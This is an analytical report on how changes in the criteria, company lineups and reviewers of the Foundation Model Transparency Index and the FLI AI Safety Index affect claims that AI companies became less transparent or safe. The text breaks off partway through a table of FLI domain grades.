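Most of that effect comes from the four newcomers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average from 49.2 to 40.7. The remaining 2.6 points come from the departure of five developers that had scored relatively well as a group. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the BigCode group averaged 62.6 in 2024.

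The team also changed its rule for which developers to score. In 2024 it scored only those that submitted a report. In 2025 it added six that hadn't but were too important to leave out. Under the 2024 rule, it would have scored only the seven companies that submitted reports in 2025. Their average was 54.1, so the published average would have fallen from 58 to 54.

Including companies that decline to report probably gives a truer picture of the industry, because those companies tend to be less open anyway. But the 2025 average of 41 can only be compared fairly with a 2024 average that also includes the companies that declined that year, and no such average exists.

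### Companies that wrote their own report both times

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the FMTI team had to write their 2025 reports from public documents. Without these two companies, the average falls only 1.9 points, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025.

| Comparison | Mean 2024 | Mean 2025 | Change in mean | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers scored (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 | |
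| Nine developers in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | −6 |
| Seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 | −6 |

A company's score probably depends partly on who writes its report. In 2025, reports that companies wrote themselves averaged 54 points, and those the team wrote averaged 25. Some of that gap must come from differences between the companies. As a rough check, Wan and colleagues picked six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something anyone can find, such as open weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. The others therefore scored about three quarters as high as the reporting companies on these indicators, but less than half as high on the whole index. Six indicators are a small basis for an estimate, but the narrower gap on them suggests that writing a report adds many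 points.

Mistral shows how this can happen. It scored 15 points in 2024 for the resources that go into a model, and none in 2025. It had earned seven of the 15, for data labor, by reporting that it used no outside data workers, which a search of public documents would probably have missed. Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek, but not Mistral, as the companies that engaged with the team's draft reports. Mistral's score may have fallen by 37 points partly because the company didn't fill in the form.

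The team's search was at least more thorough than in 2023. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the companies' websites and documents alongside the human researchers. It found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and on 17 for Mistral. The researchers then checked its findings, because some looked relevant but weren't.

Leaving out Anthropic and Mistral, though, misses a real decline in disclosure. When a company stops writing a report, the public gets less information from it, even if its other documents stay the same. Mistral also stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model. The 1.9-point fall describes only companies that were willing to report in both years, which are probably more open than the rest.

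### Seven falls and two large rises

The averages for returning companies depend heavily on IBM and Writer, which together gained 47 points while the other seven lost a combined 102. The average fall is about 11 points if only IBM is excluded and about 2 if only Mistral is. With so few companies, the median better reflects the change at a typical company, and it is −6 with or without Anthropic and Mistral.

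The answer also depends on which earlier year is used for comparison. Wan and colleagues write that scores have returned to their 2023 level, which is roughly true of the published averages (37 in 2023 and 41 in 2025). The six companies included in every edition (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. All six scores fell from 2024 to 2025, but the group kept about 7 of the 18 points it had gained the year before.

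That group average combines large gains and losses. In 2025, AI21 Labs was still 41 points above its 2023 score and Amazon 27 above, while OpenAI was 13 below and Meta 23 below. Some of the gains at AI21 Labs and Amazon came from the companies supplying their own information, which the team had searched for itself in 2023.

### Fewer companies took part

Only seven of the 23 companies that the team approached in 2025 agreed to write a report, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. Stanford CRFM describes this as a fall from 74 to 30 percent.

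These percentages also reflect a change in which companies the team approached. The two papers name 14 developers that it approached in both years. Eleven of them wrote a report in 2024 and seven did in 2025, a fall from 79 to 50 percent. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI wrote one only in 2024, and the three that refused in 2024 did not write one in 2025 either. The rest of the overall fall comes from companies new to the list, including Apple, Nvidia, Alibaba and Baidu, none of which wrote a report.

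The smaller fall is still substantial, and the grading of indicators can't have caused it directly. A longer or more demanding questionnaire might have discouraged some companies, but the reasons they gave were more varied. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell to businesses.

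Anthropic did not write a report, but its staff worked at length with the FMTI team on the team's draft. Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company put in more or less effort than the year before.

### How much could the new criteria explain?

Among companies scored in both years, scores fell by 6.1 points, and among those that also reported both times, they fell by 1.9. Both figures still reflect changes in the rubric as well as in the companies' conduct, because the team replaced or revised 91 of the 100 indicators.

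A slightly harder rubric could account for the whole fall in the average score of the seven companies that reported twice. If their 2024 disclosures would have earned about two points less on average under the 2025 criteria, their disclosure didn't decline. But if the credit for missing information and the top-five limits would have raised their 2024 scores by two points on average, the real decline was about twice as large as it looks. Nobody has published scores for the old reports under the new criteria, so the average doesn't show whether these companies disclosed more or less in 2025.

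Changes at individual companies are easier to judge, because all the companies faced the same new questions. Google, Amazon and Meta are large companies that wrote their own reports and received the same sample answers. Google lost 6 points, Amazon lost 2 and Meta lost 29. Meta started at 60, so it had more points to lose, but a rubric that was tougher for everyone doesn't readily explain why it lost so many more than the other two.

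Some of Meta's fall comes from the change in rubric. In 2024 it earned all five points for basic model properties. The team then merged these into one point, so Meta lost four points even though it disclosed the same facts for Llama 4. Meta gained two other points in the same group under the new rubric, which offset part of the loss. One was for describing the architecture in detail and the other was for saying which models Llama 4 derives from.

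Score increases may also reflect changes in the rubric rather than in companies' conduct. Only IBM and Writer reported what their models cost to build, about $10 million and $7 to 8 million respectively. This new information is valuable, but the old rubric had no indicator for cost, so either company might have disclosed it in 2024 if asked. IBM's release of the weights of its 2025 flagship is a clearer change in conduct, since outsiders could use the 2024 flagship only through IBM's own service.

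### The indicators that stayed the same

The comparison that Wan and colleagues call their most controlled one fixes both the companies and the indicators. It looks at the nine developers scored in both years and the nine indicators that didn't change. That makes 81 pairs of results, and a count of gains and losses among them would be the best single test of the decline. The paper doesn't give one. It has a table of five examples instead, all of them losses, and the authors chose them to illustrate different kinds of regression:

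| Company | Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | no disclosure |
| OpenAI | compute provider | Microsoft Azure | no disclosure |
| Amazon | versioning protocol | promises customers notice of new versions and time to switch | says it does not disclose a protocol, but gives each model a lifecycle stage |
| Meta | compute hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | type of chip and total hours, but no number of chips |
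| Mistral | open weights | open | closed |

Disclosure in 2024 and 2025 can be partly compared using four indicators that are unchanged or very nearly so: compute hardware, model stages, model objectives, and permitted and prohibited model behaviors. Both papers publish scores for groups of indicators, which in several cases are enough to work out the result on a single indicator.

AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned the compute hardware point in both 2024 and 2025, while Meta earned it only in 2024. Amazon and OpenAI didn't earn it in either year. Anthropic, Google and Mistral didn't earn it in 2025, and the group scores don't show whether they had it in 2024. So no company gained the point, and between one and four lost it.

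In 2024, Meta and Mistral each earned both points for disclosing their model's training stages and the objectives of those stages, but they lost both in 2025. Anthropic lost at least one of the two points, and IBM kept both. Only Amazon, Google and OpenAI could have gained points, and Wan and colleagues report that disclosure on these two topics fell overall.

Meta also lost its point on the fourth indicator. In 2024 it earned the point with a passage in the Llama 2 technical report that listed three categories of behavior to restrict: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine and law. The FMTI team found nothing similar for Llama 4.

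Developers lost at least seven points on these four indicators, with no confirmed gain. Anthropic and Mistral account for three of the losses, but the evidence for both companies also changed. Meta accounts for the other four, which changes in the sample, the wording or the report's author cannot explain. These are only four of the 29 points Meta lost overall, but they are all it could have lost on these indicators.

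Readers could extend this count using the scores for each indicator. The 2024 scores are in the project's repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the 2025 scores are in the company reports on the index's website. However, the paper does not plainly list the nine indicators.

### Facts that companies stopped giving

An indicator can show a drop in disclosure even if its wording changed between the two years. If a company gave a figure in 2024 but no answer in 2025, it would fail in 2025 under either wording.

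AI21 Labs told the team in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model. In 2025, its *AI21 Transparency Report* listed training compute as "Not Disclosed". The new indicator also covers how a developer measured its compute, but that made no difference because the company gave no figure.

AI21 Labs' training data is a weaker example than it looks in the table. When asked for the size of its data, the company gave the size of its models instead (398 billion parameters for the large version and 52 billion for the small one). The graders noted this and gave no point. The company may have misunderstood the question rather than decided to withhold the figure. However, it had a chance to correct its answers after seeing the first scores, and it didn't fix this one, though it gained 19 points in that phase, more than any other company.

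OpenAI disclosed less about how it enforces its usage policies. Its 2024 evidence was the GPT-4 system card (a document on a model's risks and safeguards), which described human reviewers, automated misuse detection, and penalties ranging from warnings to bans. The o3 system card has much less on enforcement, mainly that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. This suggests that OpenAI documented enforcement less fully for the newer model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had changed its enforcement or that the older description no longer applied.

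The scores also don't reflect some changes in disclosure, whether developers disclosed more or less. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it said "about 1,500 processors", with roughly 60 percent from Nvidia. It earned the point both times, although the second answer is vaguer. The company also gave readers some information about the model's languages by reporting that 80 percent of its training text was in English, but it earned no point because it named only an internal tool as its method.

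Companies have also become more explicit about refusing to disclose information. The 2025 reports state that there is no public disclosure on 33 indicators for Amazon and 30 for Google, and Anthropic's report cites proprietary information on 27. Google gave reasons for some of its refusals, for example that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. On some of the same topics, companies had previously written nothing, so the stated refusals are slightly more informative and not necessarily a sign of growing secrecy.

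### How the decline was reported

Stanford HAI announced the results on December 9, 2025 under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". It briefly mentioned the new criteria ("With this change in criteria in mind") before reporting the fall from 58 to 40. It said that the four newcomers all scored in the bottom half, but not that they account for about half of the fall. It also treated Meta's and Mistral's lower scores as direct evidence that the two companies became less transparent.

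Stanford's news site then reprinted Stanford HAI's announcement with a short summary and a new subheading that calls the result "a significant decline from last year". Neither mentions the criteria, although the half-sentence about them is still there further down.

The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index lists among its main findings that "AI companies grew less transparent this year". It presents the average scores of 37, 58 and 40 as one series without mentioning the new indicators or companies. A footnote to its chart of the 2025 results describes the categories of the old rubric, such as data labor and model basics, which don't appear in the chart.

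AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* says companies have become steadily less willing to disclose how they build their models, and calls the pattern "unambiguous". The index doesn't show a steady decline. Scores rose in 2024, and IBM and Writer ended 2025 well above their earlier scores.

Stanford CRFM is more careful on the index's home page. It says that companies "score worse this year", which is true whatever the cause. It also describes the new indicators and points out that not all companies became less transparent.

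Wan and colleagues list other possible causes before they interpret the fall from 58 to 40, and they also compare the nine returning companies separately. But their abstract presents the fall as a finding that progress "has deteriorated" without mentioning the other possible causes, and many more people will read the abstract than the section on trends.

### What the scores support

The case for a decline is strongest for Meta, which published a detailed technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Anyone can check that without the index's rubric. OpenAI and AI21 Labs withheld particular facts that they had given a year earlier, but it isn't possible to say how much this lowered their scores. Mistral's disclosure about its leading product clearly shrank when it moved to a closed model, though probably by less than the 37-point drop in its score suggests.

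It is harder to tell whether Google disclosed less in 2025. Its score fell by about as much as the typical company's, and the new criteria alone could explain that drop. But Stanford HAI notes that Google was so late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. An index that scores a company months after a release gives full credit for late documents, so its scores don't reflect this kind of delay.

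Disclosure across the industry seems more likely than not to have fallen somewhat. Losses outnumber gains on the unchanged indicators with known results, and four companies that had written reports in 2024 stopped doing so. But the data don't support a fall of 17 points or any other specific size. Among the companies that kept writing reports, average disclosure may not have fallen.

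## How have the criteria of the FLI AI Safety Index changed?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replaced or reworked most of the indicators in its AI Safety Index between the first edition, in December 2024, and the second, in July 2025. It has made smaller changes in the two editions since then.

FLI's staff use indicators as headings for the evidence they collect on each company. Expert reviewers then read all the evidence in a domain and give the company one grade for that domain. They can base that grade on a single indicator or give an indicator no weight. A new indicator therefore doesn't add or remove a fixed number of points, unlike in the FMTI, where each indicator is worth exactly one point.

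| Domain | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Safety Frameworks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance & Accountability | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Information Sharing (Transparency & Communication in 2024) | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Adding an indicator to a domain therefore doesn't increase that domain's weight, but it leaves a smaller share of that weight for the domain's other indicators. If reviewers weighed all indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Governance & Accountability would now make up 4.2 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would make up 1.7 percent.

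### From 42 indicators to 33

Only about 15 of the 42 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) have a direct successor in the Summer 2025 edition. The table shows the main changes.

| Domain | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | researchers' access to released models; risk assessments before training | methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests; independent review of safety tests |
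| Current Harms | two jailbreaking tests; carbon offsets; data crawling | Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark; two other robustness tests |
| Safety Frameworks | all eight | four stages of risk management |
| Existential Safety | the company's goals for future AI | monitoring and control of models used inside the company |
| Governance & Accountability | board; leadership; partnerships; internal review; mission statement; compliance with public commitments; military work; terms of service | three indicators on whistleblowing in place of one; lobbying (from Transparency & Communication) |
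| Information Sharing | the company's FMTI score; openness about safety tests | system prompts; intended model behavior; reporting to the G7; answering FLI's survey; reporting serious incidents |

Broader indicators still cover some of the dropped topics. For example, Company Structure & Mandate covers part of what FLI had asked about boards and mission statements.

On its website, the Future of Life Institute calls the new list "an improved set of 33 indicators". Its methodology lists five criteria for choosing indicators but gives no reasons for individual removals. Two of the criteria could explain some of the removals. One is to favor measures a company has carried out over commitments it has stated. This fits the removal of the indicator on risk assessments before training, because the 2024 evidence on Anthropic and OpenAI for that indicator consisted of promises in their safety policies.

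Another criterion is that enough public evidence exists. The FMTI and the two jailbreaking tests had no 2024 scores for xAI or Zhipu AI, two of the six companies in FLI's first edition. Stanford's AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, also had no scores for them, but FLI kept it.

The revision cut Governance & Accountability from ten indicators to five and shifted its focus from how a company is run in general to mainly whether employees can safely report problems. In 2024, only one of the ten indicators covered whistleblowing, while others covered topics such as the board, the leadership's incentives and the company's partnerships. Whistleblowing made up three of the five indicators in Summer 2025 and has made up three of four since Winter 2025.

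The eight original Safety Frameworks indicators followed the contents of the companies' own policies, such as their risk thresholds and conditions for pausing development. The four new ones come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and assigns responsibility for them. Pausing no longer has its own indicator, but the Summer 2025 reviewers still criticized every framework for being vague about it, so a topic can evidently keep affecting grades after FLI removes its indicator.

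### Higher demands under the same name

Even some of the indicators FLI kept in the first revision became more demanding. In both 2024 and Summer 2025, FLI recorded whether companies had tested their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The 2024 evidence sheet mostly gave a yes, no or partial for each type of risk. In the Summer 2025 sheet, FLI also rated how much detail each company had published and noted whether the company gave numerical results.

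In 2024, Meta received a plain "yes" for biological and cyber risks, for Llama 3.1. In Summer 2025 it again received a "yes" for both, for Llama 4, but with the remark that it gave minimal details and no quantitative results. In the 2024 format, reviewers would have seen the same answer for both models, and not how little detail Meta had given for Llama 4.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, is a clearer case because FLI lists its flagship model as GLM-4 in both editions. In the 2024 sheet, FLI credits the company with testing for cyber-offense, citing its research paper and its FLI survey answers. The Summer 2025 sheet lists no such test. The newer definition relies on model cards for evidence. These are the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, so a survey answer or a brief mention in a paper may no longer have been enough. Zhipu's grade for Risk Assessment fell from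 D+ to F, and a stricter evidence rule may well explain part of the drop.

### Winter 2025 kept 31 indicators, not 32

The Winter 2025 edition kept 31 of the previous edition's 33 indicators. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replaced the other two with one and added three on voluntary commitments, for a published total of 35. FLI reports using 32 of 34 earlier indicators, but the previous edition's stated total and list both give 33, and starting from 34 would make the new total 36. The mistake doesn't affect any grades, but anyone using FLI's description to count the indicators the two editions share would get one too many.

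The two indicators that FLI removed were one-off tests of how well models resist attack. The UK AI Security Institute ran a challenge in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, and the technology company Cisco tested models with automated jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Neither test had a procedure that FLI could repeat on newly released models, so keeping the old results would have meant grading companies on models they had since replaced.

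In their place, FLI adopted benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped run them on the newest models. These benchmarks measure resistance to jailbreaks, but also deception, overconfidence and willingness to help with bioweapons. They are a sensible replacement, but they don't measure the same thing.

FLI used different robustness tests in each of its first three editions. In 2024, it used a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI and a jailbreaking contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Summer 2026 was the first edition to repeat the previous edition's tests, so a series of comparable scores on resistance to attack can't start before Winter 2025.

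### Lobbying moved twice

FLI has assessed companies' lobbying on AI safety laws in every edition, but not always in the same domain. The indicator was in Transparency & Communication in 2024 and in Governance & Accountability in Summer 2025. In Winter 2025, FLI renamed it "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" and moved it to Information Sharing. The methodology for that edition describes the indicators FLI removed and added, but not this move.

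The move matters because the Summer 2025 reviewers gave lobbying considerable weight, lowering the governance grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety regulations. After the move, a company whose lobbying had not changed could get a better grade for governance and a worse one for information sharing. With equal weights, the indicator's share of the overall score also halved, from 3.3 to 1.7 percent, because its new domain has ten indicators rather than five.

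### Credit for signing FLI's own statement

The three indicators that FLI added on voluntary commitments cover three documents:

- the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the obligations in the EU AI Act
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks
- the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable

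FLI wanted to monitor more fully how companies participate in commitments such as those made in Seoul. This aim fits poorly with its Summer 2025 criterion of favoring what companies do over what they promise. All six companies in the first edition had signed the Seoul commitments by 2024, so they could get credit in Winter 2025 for having signed. However, FLI describes the indicator as measuring adherence, so reviewers could also mark down a signatory that hadn't kept its promises. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed in Seoul but still had no published framework in 2026.

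The Superintelligence Statement is a more awkward choice of indicator because FLI issued it, so a company can improve its grade by endorsing a policy position of the organization that publishes the grades. FLI discloses this in its methodology, and reviewers may give the indicator no weight.

The best argument for including the statement rests on the reviewers' conclusion, in every edition, that no company has an adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. If they are right, a company's willingness to wait for one is relevant to safety. There was also a precedent of sorts in 2024, when a reviewer gave companies credit because their leaders had supported an open letter from the Center for AI Safety.

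But the indicator is in Information Sharing, and endorsing a ban gives the public no information about a company's models or how it manages their risks. A company could publish everything it knows about the dangers of its models and still think a ban is bad policy. The indicator would be easier to defend in Existential Safety, where reviewers already judge companies' strategies.

This indicator probably has a small effect on scores. With equal weights, getting an A instead of an F on it raises the overall score by about 0.07 points. That could still reverse the order of two companies with close scores, such as Z.ai and Meta, which scored 1.12 and 1.10 in Winter 2025. If no company endorses the statement, the ranking stays the same, but every company may score slightly lower than it would have without the indicator. Companies had less than six weeks to respond, because FLI stopped collecting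 evidence on November 8.

Another indicator in the same domain rewards companies for answering FLI's survey. It is easier to justify, because FLI publishes the answers and readers learn from them. In 2024, FLI instead lowered a company's Transparency & Communication grade by one step if the company didn't engage with the survey. Since Summer 2025, the reviewers have decided how much answering the survey should count.

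### Incidents and military use in 2026

For the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators and added two to Current Harms. Major Safety Incidents & Response covers serious harm that a company's products caused or allegedly caused, and how the company responded. Military Use of AI covers the company's defense work and the policies and safeguards that govern it.

FLI added these criteria to track real-world harm and the use of AI in life-and-death decisions more fully. In the introduction, it cites a growing number of lawsuits over suicides and the use of AI for targeting in the US military campaign against Iran. The domain had previously consisted mostly of benchmark results, which can't measure how a company responds to a user's death.

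With the added indicators, reviewers could also lower a company's grade for conduct that no indicator covered in the 2025 editions. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually gave up their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Some of these changes came before the Winter 2025 edition, which had no indicator for military work. If a company's Current Harms grade fell in Summer 2026, after the indicator was added, the drop may reflect older decisions as well as recent ones.

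Military work returned to the index in 2026. The first edition had an indicator on military, warfare and intelligence applications in Governance & Accountability, which FLI dropped in Summer 2025. Carbon offsets have not returned, although in 2026 FLI lists environmental costs among the harms that its benchmarks don't cover. FLI plans to broaden the Current Harms domain further, so it will probably change again.

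### Changes to the survey

The reviewers' evidence also depends on what FLI asks the companies. The first survey had 85 questions on seven subjects, including cybersecurity. In Summer 2025, FLI cut it to 34 questions and focused on topics where companies publish little, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. It kept these questions for Winter 2025 so it could compare the answers.

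In 2026 FLI started asking companies to explain whether the outside groups that test their models have financial or governance ties to them or depend on their business. The question addresses a complaint by the Winter 2025 reviewers that outside evaluators weren't truly independent. It could also lower a company's grade even if its arrangements with evaluators haven't changed, because reviewers now know who paid for the tests.

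The companies that answer the survey also vary from year to year. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers in 2024. Three of seven companies responded in Summer 2025, five of eight in Winter 2025 and five of nine in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that didn't respond in 2026. xAI had answered every earlier survey, so its 2026 grades are its first that don't draw on survey answers from the company.

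### Background on the law

In Summer 2025, FLI acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" because it rewards voluntary self-regulation, while Chinese companies work under binding rules. The evidence sheets already had some notes on Chinese law, which FLI expanded into a section for each domain for Winter 2025. That edition also showed reviewers which parts of the EU Code of Practice were relevant. In 2026, FLI added state laws from California, New York and Illinois.

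FLI describes this material as context that doesn't set thresholds for grades, but it seems to have influenced the reviewers. In Winter 2025, the reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content. FLI also reported that companies generally fell below the standard of the EU Code. In 2026, FLI wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

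Giving credit for legally required practices is reasonable, since a safeguard protects people whether or not it is voluntary. But it makes Chinese companies' scores harder to compare between the 2025 editions. Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored higher in Winter 2025, which could be at least partly due to this credit rather than a change in their conduct.

### The role of SaferAI

SaferAI's role in the index has also changed. In 2024, FLI mentioned SaferAI's ratings only as related work. In Summer 2025, it imported SaferAI's assessment of the companies' safety frameworks, and the reviewers decided how to weight the parts. FLI attributed the differences between its scores and SaferAI's to those weights.

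From Winter 2025, FLI used SaferAI's indicators but left all the scoring to its own reviewers. In 2026 it also used evidence SaferAI had collected. The four indicators have kept the same names, but the Summer 2025 grades relied more on SaferAI's judgment than the later ones did.

### Who gives the grades

Only four reviewers have taken part in every edition: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.

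| Edition | Reviewers | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | | |
| Summer 2025 | 6 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | Sharon Li, Yi Zeng | |
| Summer 2026 | 7 | Robert Trager | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jessica Newman |

Bengio left because of other commitments, and Kasirzadeh because of a family emergency. In 2026, FLI called the panel "largely unchanged" and welcomed Trager, but didn't mention the two departures in its methodology. Six of the seven reviewers had also graded companies for the Winter 2025 index, so the description is fair.

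Comparing a single domain's scores between years may not be fair, because reviewers grade only the domains they know well. In 2024 at least four reviewers graded each domain. In Winter 2025 FLI required at least three, and its 2026 methodology gives no minimum. If three reviewers grade a domain and someone who grades a full letter lower replaces one of them, the domain score falls by a third of a point. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether this has happened.

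Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the reviewers in the same edition that expanded FLI's background material on Chinese law. Even if the reviewers became better at judging Chinese companies that winter, readers can't tell from the published scores whether Zeng or the new material was the reason.

### How stable the indicators are

In 2026, FLI wrote that it keeps its indicators "largely stable" to track how each company's practices change. It also printed each company's previous grade below the new one, with an arrow if the grade rose or fell.

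FLI still uses 31 of the 33 indicators from the Summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, although it has moved and renamed one of them. The first edition, from 2024, shares only about 15 indicators with the second, so comparing a 2024 grade with any later one mostly compares two different rubrics.

Keeping the same list of indicators also does less to make scores comparable between years in this index than it would in the FMTI. The list covers what reviewers should look at, but not how much a company must disclose or do to earn a given grade. FLI gives reviewers a general description of each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, a C is for serious efforts "with notable limitations". Reviewers may reasonably judge the same practice more strictly if they have just read about new legal requirements or learned that a company paid its evaluators.

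Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 are the easiest editions to compare, because only Current Harms gained indicators between them. However, the new survey questions and SaferAI's material changed the evidence behind Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. Existential Safety is probably the best domain for comparing the last three editions, because it has had the same four indicators since Summer 2025. Its main remaining differences are in the legal background and the panel.

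## What do changes in the FLI grades show?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average score of the eight companies in both editions of the FLI AI Safety Index fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The two indicators that FLI added to Current Harms probably didn't cause the drop, because most of the grades that fell were in other domains. It is much harder to tell how much the companies' conduct got worse and how much stricter the reviewers became.

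### From letters to a score

The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get a company's overall score. In Summer 2025, Anthropic's domain scores were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7, so its overall score was 2.64.

FLI then converts the score back into a letter, in effect by rounding down. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic scored 2.67 for Risk Assessment and received a C+ (2.3), although the score was closer to a B- (2.7).

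The scale is also uneven. Neighboring letter grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, except that a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. A reviewer's choice between a D- and an F therefore affects the score about twice as much as a choice between a B and a B-.

Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, so nobody outside the panel can work out from the published scores how a new indicator affected a grade. Suppose a company deserves a C (2.0) on the seven older Current Harms indicators and an F (0) on the two new ones. If a reviewer weights all nine equally, the domain score is 1.56. If the new indicators get half the weight, it is 1.0, and if they get none, it stays at 2.0. If all the reviewers did the same, the company's overall score would fall by 0.07, 0.17 or 0, respectively.

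### Scores in the four editions

| Developer | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
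| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) | |
| Mean of all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 | −0.28 |
| Mean of the six in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 | −0.11 |

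The mean grade across all companies fell by 0.28 points in the latest edition. Mistral's arrival accounts for 0.12 of that, and the fall among the eight returning companies accounts for the other 0.16. The change in which companies were graded therefore explains less of the fall than it did in the 2025 FMTI, where it explained most of it. Mistral disputes its low score, and told Axios that the index penalizes open models, which let customers build in their own safety controls.

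Most of the fall among the returning companies comes from xAI and DeepSeek, which lost 1.07 points between them. The other six fell by only 0.04 on average.

DeepSeek's score also seems too unstable to show a trend. It rose by 0.65 points in one edition and fell by 0.55 in the next. DeepSeek publishes little about its safety practices, so its grades depend heavily on how reviewers interpret missing information. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers disagreed about such companies in the 2026 governance domain. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

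### OpenAI's lower letter

OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.30. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered OpenAI's grade from a B to a B-, its overall score would fall by about 0.017, which is enough to turn a 2.31 into a C.

The letter grades also give a misleading picture of how OpenAI compares with its rivals. In December 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+. Seven months later, Axios reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.38 points, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind had grown slightly, from 0.23 to 0.27. A reader of both articles would nevertheless think that OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic and level with Google DeepMind.

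FLI's trend arrows have the same problem because they follow the letter grades. OpenAI has a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, but Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, and neither has one. FLI also gives OpenAI two different grades in the same report, a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text on overall rankings.

### Could the new indicators explain the falls?

If the new indicators on incidents and military use had lowered scores, the declines should be concentrated in the Current Harms domain. The table shows each company's letter grade in each domain in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026.

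| Developer | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B → C+ | C+ → B- | C+ → B- | D → D+ | B- → B | A- → B+ |
| OpenAI | B → C+ | C- → C | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | C+ → C | B → B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ → C+ | C → C | C+ → C | D → D | C- → C- | C → B- |
| Meta | D → D+ | D+ → D- | D+ → C- | F → F | D → D+ | D- → D+ |
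| Z.ai | D+ → F | D → C- | D- → D- | F → F | D → F | C- → D |
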